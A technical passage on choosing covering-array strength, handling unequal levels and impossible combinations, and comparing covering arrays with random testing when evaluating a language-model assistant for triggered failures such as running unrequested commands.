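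The tester can put an upper limit on c_m without counting. Each row holds only one of the vᵗ⁺¹ joint settings of any t + 1 factors, so the share is at most N/vᵗ⁺¹. With 50 rows and three levels, a strength-3 array can include at most 50/81, or 62%, of the four-way combinations. The five-row array for four on/off factors shown earlier reaches its limit of 5/8 for three-way combinations, since it includes 20 of 32.

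The share of (t + 1)-way settings that a strength-t array covers also has a lower limit, which *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* gives as 1/v. For any t + 1 factors, the array contains all vᵗ joint settings of the first t, and each appears with some level of the remaining factor. The array therefore covers at least vᵗ of the vᵗ⁺¹ joint settings of all t + 1 factors. By the same reasoning, the share is at least 1/v² two orders above the strength and 1/v³ three orders above it.

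Two arrays with the same strength and size can fall at different points between these limits. *Tuple Density* (Chen and Zhang, 2011) proposes a measure that distinguishes them, and Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2013) describe a tool that measures the coverage of any set of tests. Measuring coverage takes computer time but no model calls, so a tester can generate several arrays and keep the one with the highest c_m for the next order.

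The formula's weakest assumption is that all m-way combinations are equally likely to be triggers. The image-question tests of Wan and Wang show how inaccurate it can be. They built 64 strength-2 arrays of 25 tests each from four factors (the type and severity of each change). They then measured the share of vulnerable questions the arrays found, meaning questions that the model answered correctly under each change alone but not under some combination. For the two Qwen models they tested, the arrays found 53–57%, while 25 tests that paired every type of image change with every type of text change at maximum severity found 65–68%. Severe changes were more likely to cause failures than the uniform assumption allows.

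In the same experiment, Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations first and looked up the stored answers for each array, so random variation between calls can't explain what the arrays missed. Every strength-2 array would have found any two-way trigger, so at least 43–47% of the vulnerable questions must have had only triggers of order 3 or 4 under the four-factor description. This share is much higher than in the NASA reports, where only 7% of failures needed more than two settings, although the vulnerable questions had already passed every test with one change, which removes the simplest failures.

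### A choice between strengths 2, 3 and 4

Suppose the tester in the running example thinks order 2 is most likely but is quite unsure, and gives orders 1 to 5 probabilities of 20%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 5%. The arrays are the smallest known for ten three-level factors. The table gives the share of combinations that each array includes. Where the order is above the array's strength, the share is a range between the lower and upper limits.

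| Order m | π_m | Strength 2 (14 tests) | Strength 3 (45 tests) | Strength 4 (159 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 33–52% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 15% | 11–17% | 33–56% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 4–6% | 11–19% | 33–65% |
| Chance of including the trigger | | 65–71% | 86–89% | 97–98% |

For strength 3, the last row is the sum of 20% + 35% + 25% = 80% for the orders that the array covers fully, 5 to 8.3 points for order 4, and 0.6 to 0.9 points for order 5. The limits for each order are wide but have little effect on the total, because the tester gives the high orders little probability.

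Going from strength 2 to 3 takes 31 more tests and raises the chance of including the trigger by about 20 percentage points. Going from 3 to 4 takes another 114 tests and adds about 10 points, so each extra test adds roughly one-seventh as much as in the first step. Strength 5 would bring the chance to 100%, but gaining the last two or three points takes 483 tests.

If the tester used the NASA figures instead, and assumed that the last 2% of failures were four-way, strength 2 would include the trigger 95–96% of the time and strength 3 about 99%, so there would be little reason to go above pairs. The choice between 14 tests and 159 depends almost entirely on how often the tester believes a failure needs three or four settings.

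The percentages in the table would equal the chance of seeing the failure only if the trigger caused it every time. When the triggered failure rate is low, repeating each row is valuable, and 600 calls allow 42 runs per row at strength 2, 13 at strength 3 and only three at strength 4.

### Rules for a safety margin

Many testers won't write down a full set of probabilities and will want a rule that turns an estimate of m directly into a strength. Three such rules each give a different answer for the tester above.

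Setting the strength to the point estimate, the order the tester believes is most likely, gives strength 2. Because this rule ignores uncertainty, it leaves about a 30–35% chance of never running the trigger. It is adequate when nearly all of the probability lies at or below the estimate.

Adding one to the estimate gives strength 3, and 86–89%. Kuhn and colleagues suggested a similar rule in 2004, but they started from the highest order seen rather than the most likely one. They wrote that if a long history of failures in similar applications never involved more than four factors, it might be appropriate to test all 5-way combinations. Under their rule, a tester with even one four-way case among past failures would need strength 5.

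The extra unit of strength is useful even if the estimate is right. An array of strength m + 1 combines each m-way trigger with every level of every other factor, so the trigger appears in at least v rows. With three levels and a 20% failure rate per call, one call to each of three rows has a 49% chance of showing the failure, compared with 20% for one row. The extra rows also help when one level of another factor prevents the failure. In the example where a hostile user stops the failure, a strength-4 array combines Swahili, twenty turns and code execution with each of the three tones, so two of those rows can still fail.

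The number of tests added by the extra unit of strength depends on the number of levels per factor, which the rule doesn't take into account. In the running example, the extra unit slightly more than triples the number of tests, but for 20 factors with five levels each, Kuhn and colleagues report 444 tests for three-way coverage and 3,019 for four-way coverage, almost seven times as many.

An upper confidence limit adapts the margin to the uncertainty in the estimate. The tester picks the smallest strength that leaves at most a 5% chance of a higher order. In the example this is 4, which raises the chance of including the trigger to 97–98%. A more certain estimate would give a lower strength. However, small samples produce very high limits. If a tester has traced ten failures and all of them needed at most three settings, as many as 26% of failures could still need more, at 95% confidence.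 Getting this figure below 5% takes 59 traced failures with no exceptions. No sample can put a limit on the highest order, so the tester always has to accept some share of failures above the chosen strength.

Testers often let the budget decide instead. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, say that in practice t can be whatever makes the tests fit the budget. They add that faults may involve more than t parameters, so testers typically combine covering arrays with other techniques such as random testing. Letting the budget decide is sensible for a driving simulator that gives the same result each time. But with 600 model calls, it would mean strength 5 and one call for each of 483 tests. The tester would use 324 calls to gain the last two or three points of inclusion and have too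 few left to rerun the other rows.

With these probabilities, strength 3 gives the best balance between detection and number of tests. Strength 4 is worth the extra tests if missing a failure would be serious and the trigger is reliable enough to show up in three calls. However, all of the rules assume that the estimate refers to triggers. In the additive example, an analyst who reported the fitted order of 1 and added one for safety would choose strength 2, and 14 tests would include the three-way trigger between 33% and 52% of the time.

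## Unequal levels, unequal strength and forbidden combinations

One pass through a strength-4 array takes 159 of the tester's 600 calls. That figure assumes ten factors with three levels each, all covered to the same strength, and real designs are rarely that uniform. A single factor with many levels can make the array several times larger. Raising the strength for only a few factors can keep the array small. Rules that exclude impossible combinations can make it larger or smaller.

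### One factor with twenty languages

When factors have unequal numbers of levels, a strength-t array needs at least as many rows as the product of the t largest level counts, and this lower bound often determines the array's size. Cohen (2004), in *Designing Test Suites for Software Interaction Testing*, compared several programs on such designs. For a design with 19 factors, the two largest with seven and six levels, the best programs covered every pair in 42 tests, which equals the bound. The bound matters less when there are many factors of similar size. For 75 factors with two to four levels, it is 12 rows, but the smallest array Cohen reports has 21.

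Suppose the tester in the running example tests 20 languages instead of three and leaves the other nine factors unchanged. The floor on the number of rows rises from 9 to 60 at strength 2, from 27 to 180 at strength 3 and from 81 to 540 at strength 4. Strengths 3 and 4 need more rows than this floor. At strength 3, the rows for each language must cover every pair of settings of the other nine factors, which takes at least 13 rows, so 20 languages need at least 260.

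The tester can find an upper limit by starting with the 45-row array for three languages, which already includes every three-way combination of the other nine factors. Each of the other 17 languages needs only its own strength-2 array for those nine factors, which takes at most 14 rows. The upper limit is 45 + 17 × 14 = 283 rows. The same reasoning gives the range for strength 4.

| Strength | Smallest known array, 3 languages | Rows for each extra language | Rows needed for 20 languages |
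|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 3 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 13–14 | 260–283 |
| 4 | 159 | 39–45 | 780–924 |

Strength 4 no longer fits the budget, and strength 3 leaves room for only two calls per row.

Merging levels shrinks the array but makes failures specific to one level harder to detect. The tester could sort the 20 languages into three groups of seven, seven and six, perhaps by how much training text exists in each, and write each prompt in one language from the group. This brings the array back to 45 rows. Suppose the assistant fails only in Swahili, after twenty turns, with code execution available. The array is certain to contain a row with Swahili's group and the other two settings, but that row has only a one-in-seven chance of being in Swahili. Merging therefore divides the triggered failure rate by seven, so a rate of 20% becomes about 3%.

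The tester could avoid this by running each row in every language of its group. Each group appears in 15 of the 45 rows, so each of the 20 languages would run 15 times. That takes 300 calls, more than the 283 for the unmerged array. Merging therefore saves calls only if the languages in a group tend to fail together, and the tester needs some evidence that they do.

Splitting the factor doesn't lower the minimum number of rows either. The tester could replace language with two factors, five language families and four languages within each, so that no factor has more than five levels. But specifying Swahili now takes two settings, so the three-way trigger becomes four-way. A strength-4 array needs at least 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 rows, the same minimum as for the unsplit factor at strength 3.

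### Higher strength for some factors

A large factor forces the array to have many rows, but the tester can use those rows to cover the smaller factors more thoroughly. The 45-row array described earlier consists of 15 sets of three rows, and within each set every factor takes each of its three levels once. The tester can give each set to a different language and add one more such set for each of the other five languages. The resulting 60 rows combine every language with every level of the other factors, as strength 2 requires. With no further rows, they also contain every three-way combination of the other nine factors.

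Cohen found the same effect in a design with 2 ten-level factors and 20 three-level factors. Covering all pairs takes 100 rows, which is also enough to cover every three-way combination of the three-level factors. Covering the whole design at strength 3 took 304 rows.

A variable-strength array has higher strength for some groups of factors than for the rest. *Upper bounds on the sizes of variable strength covering arrays* (Moura, Raaphorst and Stevens, 2019) defines it by a list of groups of factors, and the array must contain every joint setting of the factors in each group. An ordinary strength-2 array for ten factors is the case where the list contains all 45 pairs.

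Cohen credits Gargano and colleagues with the first variable-strength arrays, which guaranteed coverage of pairs only within chosen groups. The developers of AETG also suggested mixing strengths, and IBM had an internal tool that let testers choose a strength for each subset. Cohen's thesis added a formal model and the first table of sizes. For 15 three-level factors, covering all pairs takes 16 tests. Raising four of the factors to strength 3 takes 27, the minimum for any group at that strength, and so does raising three separate groups of three. A group of six takes 33 tests, a group of nine takes 50, and all fifteen take 67. Later tables by Colbourn and colleagues list a 57-row array for all fifteen, so the saving from raising only some factors is somewhat smaller than in Cohen's figures.

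Suppose the tester in the original ten-factor design suspects that the serious failures involve language, earlier conversation, tool access and persona. Strength 4 within this group needs 81 rows, one for each combination of the four factors' levels. If the tester fills in the other six factors at random, those rows will almost certainly also cover every pair of levels across the ten factors. Strength 4 across all ten factors needs 159 rows, about twice as many.

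Filling in the other factors by formula gives much better coverage for the same 81 rows. Number the levels of each factor 0, 1 and 2, and let L, C, T and P stand for the levels of language, conversation, tool access and persona. The other factors take these levels, modulo 3:

| Factor | Level |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | L + C + T |
| Topic | L + C + P |
| User's stated role | L + 2T + 2P |
| Tone | C + 2T + 2P |
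| Requested format | L + 2C + T + 2P |
| Spelling | L + 2C + 2T + P |

The formulas are chosen so that the levels of two factors never determine the level of a third. Any three columns therefore contain all 27 of their settings, so the array has strength 3. The 81 rows also contain every four-way setting for 180 of the 210 groups of four factors. In each of the other 30 groups, three factors determine the fourth, so the rows contain only a third of the four-way settings. For example, language, conversation and tool access determine prompt length.

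| Design | Tests | Three-way combinations included | Four-way combinations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 3 everywhere | 45 | 100% | 33–56% |
| Strength 4 in one group, other factors random | 81 | about 95% | 100% in the group, about 63% elsewhere |
| Strength 4 in one group, other factors by formula | 81 | 100% | 100% in the group, 90% overall |
| Strength 4 everywhere | 159 | 100% | 100% |

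Under the tester's earlier probabilities for each interaction order, the 81-row formula array has a 95% chance of including the trigger, compared with 86–89% for the 45-row array and 97–98% for the 159-row array. It also leaves enough calls to run each row seven times instead of three. However, the formulas work only because all ten factors have three levels, so a design with 20 languages would need a different construction.

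### Choosing the group

To choose a group, the tester needs to know which factors interact as well as how many. The most direct evidence comes from failures already traced to their triggers. If all of the triggers use only language, conversation, tool access and persona, those four factors form the group. The tester needs a fairly large number of traced failures, though. As with estimates of the interaction order, even if the triggers of ten failures all fall within the group, up to 26% of triggers could still involve factors outside it.

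The interaction terms in a regression are a poor guide to which groups of factors to cover, because a purely additive model has none. The cells that the model predicts will fail are more useful, because they show which factors must be at particular levels for a failure to occur.

Cohen gives other reasons for choosing a group that don't depend on a statistical estimate. Testers may have seen pairs of components fail together and suspect a larger interaction, some components may have changed since the last round of tests, or a fault in some parts of the system may have worse consequences. For an assistant, the last reason would favour including tool access and any factors that might affect its tool use, even if no failure has appeared there yet.

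If the group is wrong, the loss depends on how the tester filled in the other factors. With random levels, a four-way trigger outside the group has about a 63% chance of appearing in the 81 rows. The tester has also run 36 more tests than strength 3 requires, without a guarantee of covering three-way triggers outside the group. With the formulas, a wrong choice usually loses no four-way coverage, because 179 of the other 209 groups are fully covered too.

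Moura and colleagues also give a general upper bound on the size of a variable-strength array, which replaces C(k,t) in the simple bound for ordinary arrays with the number of groups on the list. The bound is very loose when most of the groups are small, because it treats every group as if it were as large as the largest. For Cohen's 15 factors with four of them at strength 3, the list has 99 pairs and four triples, and the bound is 211 rows, while Cohen's array has 27.

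The list of groups can also reflect the order of events, which ordinary covering arrays ignore. Suppose the factors are the tones of 30 successive user messages, each with three levels, and only three consecutive messages can interact. The tester can take three columns that cover all 27 joint settings and repeat them in order across the 30 messages. Any three consecutive messages then use all three columns, so 27 rows are enough for a conversation of any length. Moura and colleagues discuss a circular version of this design, in which the number of rows also stops growing as factors are added.

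### Impossible combinations

The arrays so far allow any level to appear with any other. Suppose the tester replaces the tone factor with the result of the last tool call, which can be nothing, a web page or an error message. An assistant without tools can't have received an error message from one, but an ordinary array has to include that combination, and does in about one row in nine.

The tester can't run those rows, so everything else in them goes untested too. Each row contains 44 other pairs and 112 three-way combinations that don't involve the impossible pair. In a 14-row array, many pairs appear only once, so losing one row leaves some pairs untested. Five such rules, each for a different pair of factors, would make about 45% of the rows unusable.

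Changing the offending level by hand can also leave gaps. If the tester gives the assistant web search in the impossible row, that row no longer combines "no tools" with its levels of the other factors, and it may have been the only row that did.

An invalid row does more harm when nobody notices it. Suppose a twenty-page prompt after twenty turns exceeds the assistant's input limit, so every row with those two settings returns an error. The grader finds no unrequested command and records a pass, and the tester counts all 45 pairs in the row as tested even though the model never processed any of them. Testers call this masking, because one combination hides the effects of the others.

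Refusals can mask failures too. If the assistant always refuses a hostile user who asks about computer security, the tester can't learn from rows with those two settings whether the other settings would make it run unrequested commands. The refusal is a valid result for that pair, but the tester still needs to cover the other combinations in rows where the assistant doesn't refuse. One solution is to test the pair separately and regenerate the array without it.

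Array generators usually accept a list of excluded combinations. *Higher Strength Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the online supplement to a 2013 conference paper, describes the input format for CASA, a program that builds arrays by simulated annealing. The tester numbers every level of every factor, and the line "-10 -12" means that levels 10 and 12 can't appear in the same test. CASA then excludes that pair from its coverage goal and from every row.

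The 2013 experiments used five Unix programs. For one of them, *flex*, 26 tests covered all pairs and 55 covered all triples. The 26 tests also covered 98.5% of the triples. This is far more than the 33–52% for the running example, but *flex* is an unusual design. Its first test alone covered 67% of the individual settings, so its factors must have averaged only about 1.5 settings each.

The tester's list of exclusions may also imply others. Suppose an error message from a code run requires code execution, and code execution requires a paid account. Then no free account can have such an error message, although the list has no rule for that pair. If the generator doesn't detect this, it will search for a row that can't exist. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, derive all such implied exclusions before building an array.

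### Why exclusions can add or remove tests

Excluding a pair can make an array smaller or larger. The array no longer has to cover that pair, which can save rows. But fewer rows are valid, so covering the remaining combinations may take more rows.

Serra and colleagues give an example with five on/off factors, which need six tests to cover every pair when there are no exclusions. Suppose the factors are a long prompt, a persona, web search, code execution and a general switch that enables tools. If the only rule is that code execution needs tools enabled, the minimum is still six. If web search needs them too, it falls to five:

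| Test | Long prompt | Persona | Web search | Code execution | Tools enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | on | on |
| 3 | off | off | on | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | off | off | off |
| 5 | on | off | off | off | off |

If a third rule requires the persona to have tools enabled as well, test 4 has to enable tools. Only test 5 then has tools disabled, and it has a long prompt, so no test combines a short prompt with tools disabled. Serra and colleagues confirm that no other five-test array works, so the minimum goes back up to six.

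They also generated 300 random problems with 10 to 50 on/off factors and 1 to 80 excluded pairs. In 76 of them, including all 50 with 80 excluded pairs, the exclusions contradicted each other and no valid array existed. Among the problems they could solve exactly, one to ten exclusions generally increased the minimum number of tests. With twenty or more, the minimum rose in some problems and fell in others. NIST's generator, ACTS, produced an array even for the 76 problems with no solution, so it's worth checking every row against the exclusions before paying for any calls.

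These results cover only on/off factors at strength 2, with exclusions chosen at random. Real exclusions tend to follow a pattern, and some patterns reliably add tests. For example, suppose an assistant has eight plug-ins and can use only one at a time. If prompt length is also a factor, each plug-in has to be tested with both a long and a short prompt, which takes at least 16 tests. Without the restriction, these nine on/off factors would need only six. The eight plug-ins in effect act as a single factor with many levels, which raises the minimum number of tests just as the 20 languages do.

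### Improbable combinations

With language models, few combinations of prompt features are strictly impossible. A hostile student could write twenty pages of Swahili about finance, with many spelling errors, and ask for the answer in JSON. Hardly anyone will do this, but the model will accept the prompt and respond. Whether to exclude such a combination is a judgement that depends on what the tester wants to learn.

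Excluding improbable combinations is risky when the aim is to find failures. Suppose the tester excludes Swahili with code execution, thinking that few Swahili speakers use it. The array then cannot include the trigger that combines Swahili, twenty turns and code execution, whatever its strength. A run without failures would provide no evidence about one cell in nine, and people who attack a system on purpose have good reason to try unusual prompts.

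Excluding one improbable pair may not reduce the number of calls either. In the problems Serra and colleagues solved, a few exclusions generally added tests. In the 20-language design, suppose the tester decides that the customer-service persona makes sense only in English and Spanish. This removes 18 pairs from the list, but each of the other 18 languages must still appear with three tones, so it still needs three rows and the minimum stays at 60.

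A compromise is to remove the pair from the list of combinations that the array must cover, but still allow it in the rows. This can never increase the minimum size, since any array that met the full requirement still qualifies. The 2013 work on Unix programs similarly separates hard constraints from soft ones. In this field, a hard constraint usually means a combination that cannot run, and a soft constraint means one that the tester would rather not test. Treating improbable prompts as soft constraints prevents the tester's judgment of what is realistic from making a failure impossible to find.

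If a language model writes the prompts, it may also make odd combinations more ordinary without being asked. Given "hostile", "professional" and "one sentence", it might write something merely curt, and the row would no longer contain the hostile level the array assigned to it. The tester would see a pass for a combination that never reached the assistant. Checking the finished prompts against their assigned levels catches this and requires no calls to the assistant under test.

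## Sampling combinations at random instead

Before running a covering array, the tester has to choose a strength, list the impossible combinations, and find a program or table that gives a small enough array. The tester can instead skip these steps and draw each row at random, giving every level of a factor the same chance. Software engineers call this random testing. It needs no estimate of the interaction order, and the tester can stop or add rows at any point. In many designs, it is nearly as likely as a covering array to include the combination that triggers the failure.

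### The chance of including a trigger

By the reasoning behind the simple bound, the chance that N random rows include a particular m-way combination at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/vᵐ)ᴺ.

This formula doesn't include the number of factors or a strength. The same rows have some chance of including a trigger of any order.

Suppose the tester draws vᵗ random rows, the fewest an array of strength t could have under Colbourn's lower limit. The chance of missing a given t-way combination is then (1 − 1/vᵗ) raised to the power vᵗ. This is always below 1/e, or about 37%, so the chance of including the combination is always at least 63%. With three levels, the chance of inclusion is 65% for pairs, using 9 rows, and 64% for triples, using 27.

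Real arrays usually need more rows than this minimum, and the extra rows make a random suite of the same size more likely to include a given trigger. The table gives this chance for random suites of several sizes in the running example. The first four sizes are those of the smallest known arrays of strength 2 to 5.

| Random rows | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
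| 14 | 81% | 41% | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| 45 | 99.5% | 82% | 43% | 17% | 6% |
| 159 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 86% | 48% | 20% |
| 483 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 86% | 48% |
| 600 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 92% | 56% |

Given the tester's earlier probabilities for each interaction order, 45 random rows have an 83% chance of including the trigger, compared with 86–89% for the 45-row strength-3 array. With 159 rows, the chance is 95% for random rows and 97–98% for an array. Going from 45 to 159 random rows adds about 13 points, which is more than switching from random rows to an array of the same size adds.

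Random rows do much worse at including every combination. On average, 45 of them leave 593 of the 3,240 three-way combinations untested. In *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation of a Grid Computer Network*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei calculated that, for designs of 10 to 25 factors with 2 to 10 levels, random testing needs on average 3.9 times as many tests as a covering array to include every pair, 3.8 times as many for triples and 3.2 times as many for four-way combinations.

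But a tester looking for failures only needs to cover the combinations that trigger them. Suppose 80 random rows all pass. If a three-way trigger always caused the failure, each row would have at least a 1 in 27 chance of failing, and all 80 would pass less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore rule out such triggers with 95% confidence, even though about 158 three-way combinations remain untested. The table compares the number of tests needed for each purpose.

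| Order | Smallest known array | Random rows to rule out a trigger with 95% confidence | Random rows until fewer than one combination is missing on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 26 | 51 |
| 3 | 45 | 80 | 215 |
| 4 | 159 | 242 | 785 |
| 5 | 483 | 727 | 2,673 |

Random testing needs 1.5 to 1.9 times as many calls as the array if 95% confidence is enough, and about four to six times as many if the tester wants to see every combination. These ratios use the smallest known arrays, so random testing compares better with the larger arrays that general-purpose generators often produce.

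### More factors, small budgets and exclusions

The main theoretical work comparing random testing with covering all t-way combinations is Arcuri and Briand's *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (2012). Its theorems give the probability that random tests detect a fault that appears only when several features are combined.

When there are no exclusions, random testing becomes more effective as the number of features grows, and in the limit it is as effective as covering. This is because adding factors makes the covering array longer, while a random suite's chance of including a particular trigger depends only on its number of rows. In the running example, at strength 3 with three levels, the smallest known array has 27 rows for four factors, 45 for twelve and 57 for fifteen. Random suites of those sizes include a given three-way trigger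 with probability 64%, 82% and 88%.

At very large scales the difference almost disappears. For 54 three-level factors at strength 6, the two-stage method described earlier needs at most 13,162 rows. The same number of random rows would miss a particular six-way trigger about once in 70 million attempts. They would leave around 270 of the 18.8 billion six-way combinations untested, but the failure is very unlikely to depend on one of those.

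Arcuri and Briand also point out that random testing gives a minimum chance of detection at any interaction order when the budget is too small for a full array. With 100 calls, the tester in the running example can't finish the 159-row strength-4 array, but 100 random rows have a 71% chance of including any given four-way trigger and a 34% chance of including any given five-way trigger. Stopping a published array after 100 rows gives no such minimum chance, because its rows may be in arbitrary order.

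This advantage is smaller if the tester generates the array with the density algorithm, because each row then covers at least as many new combinations as a random row would on average. After 100 rows, the array includes at least 71% of all four-way combinations, the same share as the random suite. However, this guarantee holds only for the interaction order that the tester set the algorithm to cover.

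Another argument for random testing is that random tests take less time to generate. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compare random tests that take one unit of time each with systematic tests that take c units each. They show that once c is large enough, random testing is better on average, both for reaching a given degree of confidence that a program is correct and for finding the most errors in a fixed time. Arcuri and Briand similarly expect random testing to do better in some realistic systems with hundreds or thousands of features, where generating an array takes a lot of computation. This argument matters little for a ten-factor evaluation of a language model, because the tester generates the array only once and the main expense of each test, the model call and the grading, is the same either way.

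Arcuri and Briand show that when some combinations are impossible, random testing can do arbitrarily worse than covering. Suppose an assistant has a master switch for tools and ten plug-ins, and no plug-in can be on while the switch is off. There are 1,024 valid cells with the switch on but only one with it off. Now suppose the assistant invents medical doses whenever the switch is off. A single setting triggers this failure, so even a strength-1 array will include it, and that array needs only two tests. A random draw from the valid cells has a 1 in 1,025 chance of finding the failure, so 600 calls have just a 44% chance. With twenty plug-ins the chance is 0.06%, and each further plug-in roughly halves it.

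The tester could fix this case by drawing the switch's setting first and drawing the plug-ins only when the switch is on, so that half the rows have the switch off. That works when one factor controls the others in an obvious way. With dozens of overlapping rules, it's hard to tell which settings a random draw will almost never pick. A covering array avoids the problem even if the tester doesn't notice it.

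### Comparisons on software

Many studies have compared the two methods, and some report no difference. The formula explains most of this disagreement. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing for detecting interaction triggered failures* (2015) measured how well test suites of equal size cover triggering combinations of different orders. Covering arrays were 10 to 30% better than random tests when the strength equalled the order of the trigger. The advantage was much smaller for lower-order triggers and sometimes absent for higher-order ones.

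The running example shows the same pattern. When the array's strength equals the fault's order, the array always includes the trigger, while a random suite of the same size includes it 81–86% of the time. For a two-way trigger, the 45-row array is only half a percentage point more likely to include it than 45 random rows. For a four-way trigger, the array includes 33–56% of four-way combinations and the random suite includes 43% on average, so either could be ahead. An experiment that doesn't control for fault order will mix these three situations and may well show no overall difference.

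The 2015 comparison also covered adaptive random testing, which chooses each random test to be as different as possible from the tests already chosen. It does better than plain random testing, although how much better depends on the implementation. The method uses the settings of earlier tests but not whether they passed or failed.

Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) compared the two methods on real code. They used the Siemens suite, a standard set of programs with known faulty versions, and added further faults by making small changes to the code. Covering suites did as well as random ones or better in most cases. Random suites did better in a few cases, by a very small margin, and overall the two methods differed less than the researchers thought most people would expect.

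The largest of these studies, *An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing*, tried to explain when the choice matters. It used nine real programs, including six Unix-style tools and libraries such as *grep* and *gzip*, the website software Drupal, and the Linux kernel. For each program, the researchers varied how many of the relevant factors the tester knew, how many of the exclusions the tester knew, and how often the faults caused tests to fail. They measured the average proportion of faults that each method detected in each of the resulting 1,683 scenarios.

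Covering arrays were no worse than either rival in 98% of the scenarios. This figure includes many ties, because it counts every scenario where a statistical test didn't place them below the best method. The methods differed significantly on faults that were hard to detect because few tests triggered them. Adaptive random testing matched covering arrays in 96% of scenarios, but could take up to 3.5 times as long to run on programs with many exclusions.

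When a program had many exclusions and the tester didn't know them, a large random suite found as many faults as the other methods and took much less effort to generate. Covering arrays lose their advantage here because rows that violate an unknown exclusion don't test the combinations they were supposed to. The advantage that Arcuri and Briand's theorem gives covering arrays under exclusions therefore depends on the tester having a fairly complete list of those exclusions. An evaluator who has just connected an assistant to a new set of tools may not have one.

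In Kuhn and colleagues' study of network simulation, random testing appeared to do better than covering arrays at low strength. The simulator has 14 settings, which give about 31 million configurations. Some of these cause a deadlock, where the simulated network stops making progress. The researchers ran one covering array at each strength with five different amounts of network traffic and compared each result with the average of eight random suites of the same size.

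| Strength | Tests | Deadlocks found by the array | Deadlocks found by random tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.25–0.75 |
| 3 | 161 | 2–3 | 3 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 10.1–13.3 |

The differences at strengths 2 and 4 were statistically significant. Kuhn and colleagues explain the result at strength 2 by counting combinations. The 28 random tests included 94% of the pairs, but they included 50% of the four-way combinations and 31% of the five-way ones, compared with 43% and 22% for the array. If deadlocks need four or five particular settings, the random tests were more likely to trigger them. They recommend that array generators fill entries not needed for coverage with random values, because constant or repeating values waste a chance to include more of the larger combinations.

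The evidence for a difference at strength 2 is weak, though. About 2% of all the simulations ended in a deadlock, so 28 tests would find none nearly 60% of the time, however they were chosen. The five zeros also come from the same 28 configurations, so they are closer to one result than to five. Counting deadlocks isn't quite the right measure for a covering array either, because it is meant to find at least one example of each cause.

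Both methods work poorly when the factors and levels describe the system badly. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) ran covering arrays on industrial control software with injected faults. On average, strength-2 arrays detected 52% of the faults, strength-3 arrays 57% and strength-4 arrays 60%. The paper concludes that real faults may have higher orders than earlier literature suggested.

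That would favour random testing, since it makes no assumption about interaction order. However, the paper also says that the programs' behaviour depends on timing and on the exact values of continuous inputs, and neither method would find faults that depend on these if it drew from the same few levels. A random suite can include other values more easily than an array can. For a language model, the tester could draw any prompt length up to twenty pages, instead of choosing among one sentence, one page and twenty pages.

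### Estimating how often failures happen

Random testing can also measure a failure rate, which a covering array can't do. Bernot, Bouaziz and Legall (1997) explain the difference. If a tester picks tests by a fixed rule and they all pass, confidence in the system is only as good as the rule. For a covering array, the rule is the assumption that no trigger has more than t settings. If the tester instead draws tests at random from a known distribution, the tester can use probability theory to estimate the system's reliability numerically.

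The relevant distribution for this purpose is that of real use, which software engineers call the operational profile. Suppose the tester draws 600 prompts in proportion to how often users send them, and the assistant runs an unrequested command in 12 of them. The estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.5%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test would approach the true rate. This holds for failures of any interaction order, even if the tester hasn't thought of the factors that cause them.

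The share of failing rows in a covering array has no such meaning. If the Swahili trigger always causes the failure, at least one of the array's 45 rows fails, so the failure rate in the array is at least 2.2%, compared with the one in a million assumed earlier for real use. The tester also can't put a confidence interval around the 2.2%, because a program chose the rows to differ from one another rather than sampling them from a population.

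Drawing cells evenly and weighting each result by how common its cell is in real use would give an unbiased but very poor estimate. Suppose each factor has one level that accounts for 90% of real use, as English might for language and "none" for persona. The cell that combines all ten common levels then makes up 35% of real use, but 600 even draws have only a 1% chance of including it. Nearly all such samples would miss a third of real use, and estimates from the rest would depend almost entirely on one prompt.

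Random sampling also helps with deciding when to stop testing. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) compare this to working out how many training examples a machine-learning system needs to infer an accurate model. They adapt results from learning theory to give an upper limit on the number of random tests needed for a chosen level of adequacy, and check the limit on a large set of Java programs and an autonomous driving system.

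Chen, Kuo and Liu note in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing* that neither the operational profile nor an even draw is generally designed to find as many failures as possible. A tester with a good guess about where failures are can do better than both. For example, drawing Swahili, twenty turns and code execution half the time each, instead of a third of the time, raises the chance that 45 rows include the trigger from 82% to 99.8%. If the tester guesses wrong and draws each a quarter of the time, the chance falls to 51%.

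### When the guarantee is worth having

A covering array includes every t-way combination, however rare its settings are. This matters most when some settings are much rarer than others. In the design with 20 languages, the strength-3 array needs at most 283 rows. If the tester draws 283 rows at random, with all languages equally likely, a three-way trigger that doesn't involve language is almost certain to appear, but one that involves Swahili has a 79% chance of appearing. On average, the random rows leave out about 1,340 of the 6,480 three-way combinations that include a language. If the tester draws languages in proportion to real use and Swahili makes up 1% of it, the chance of including the Swahili trigger drops to 27%.

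A random suite can have a good chance of finding a failure, averaged over all possible triggers, while nearly all the combinations it misses involve less common languages or whichever factor has the most levels. A developer who has promised that the assistant behaves safely in every supported language would therefore want the covering array, even if both suites were expected to find the same number of failures.

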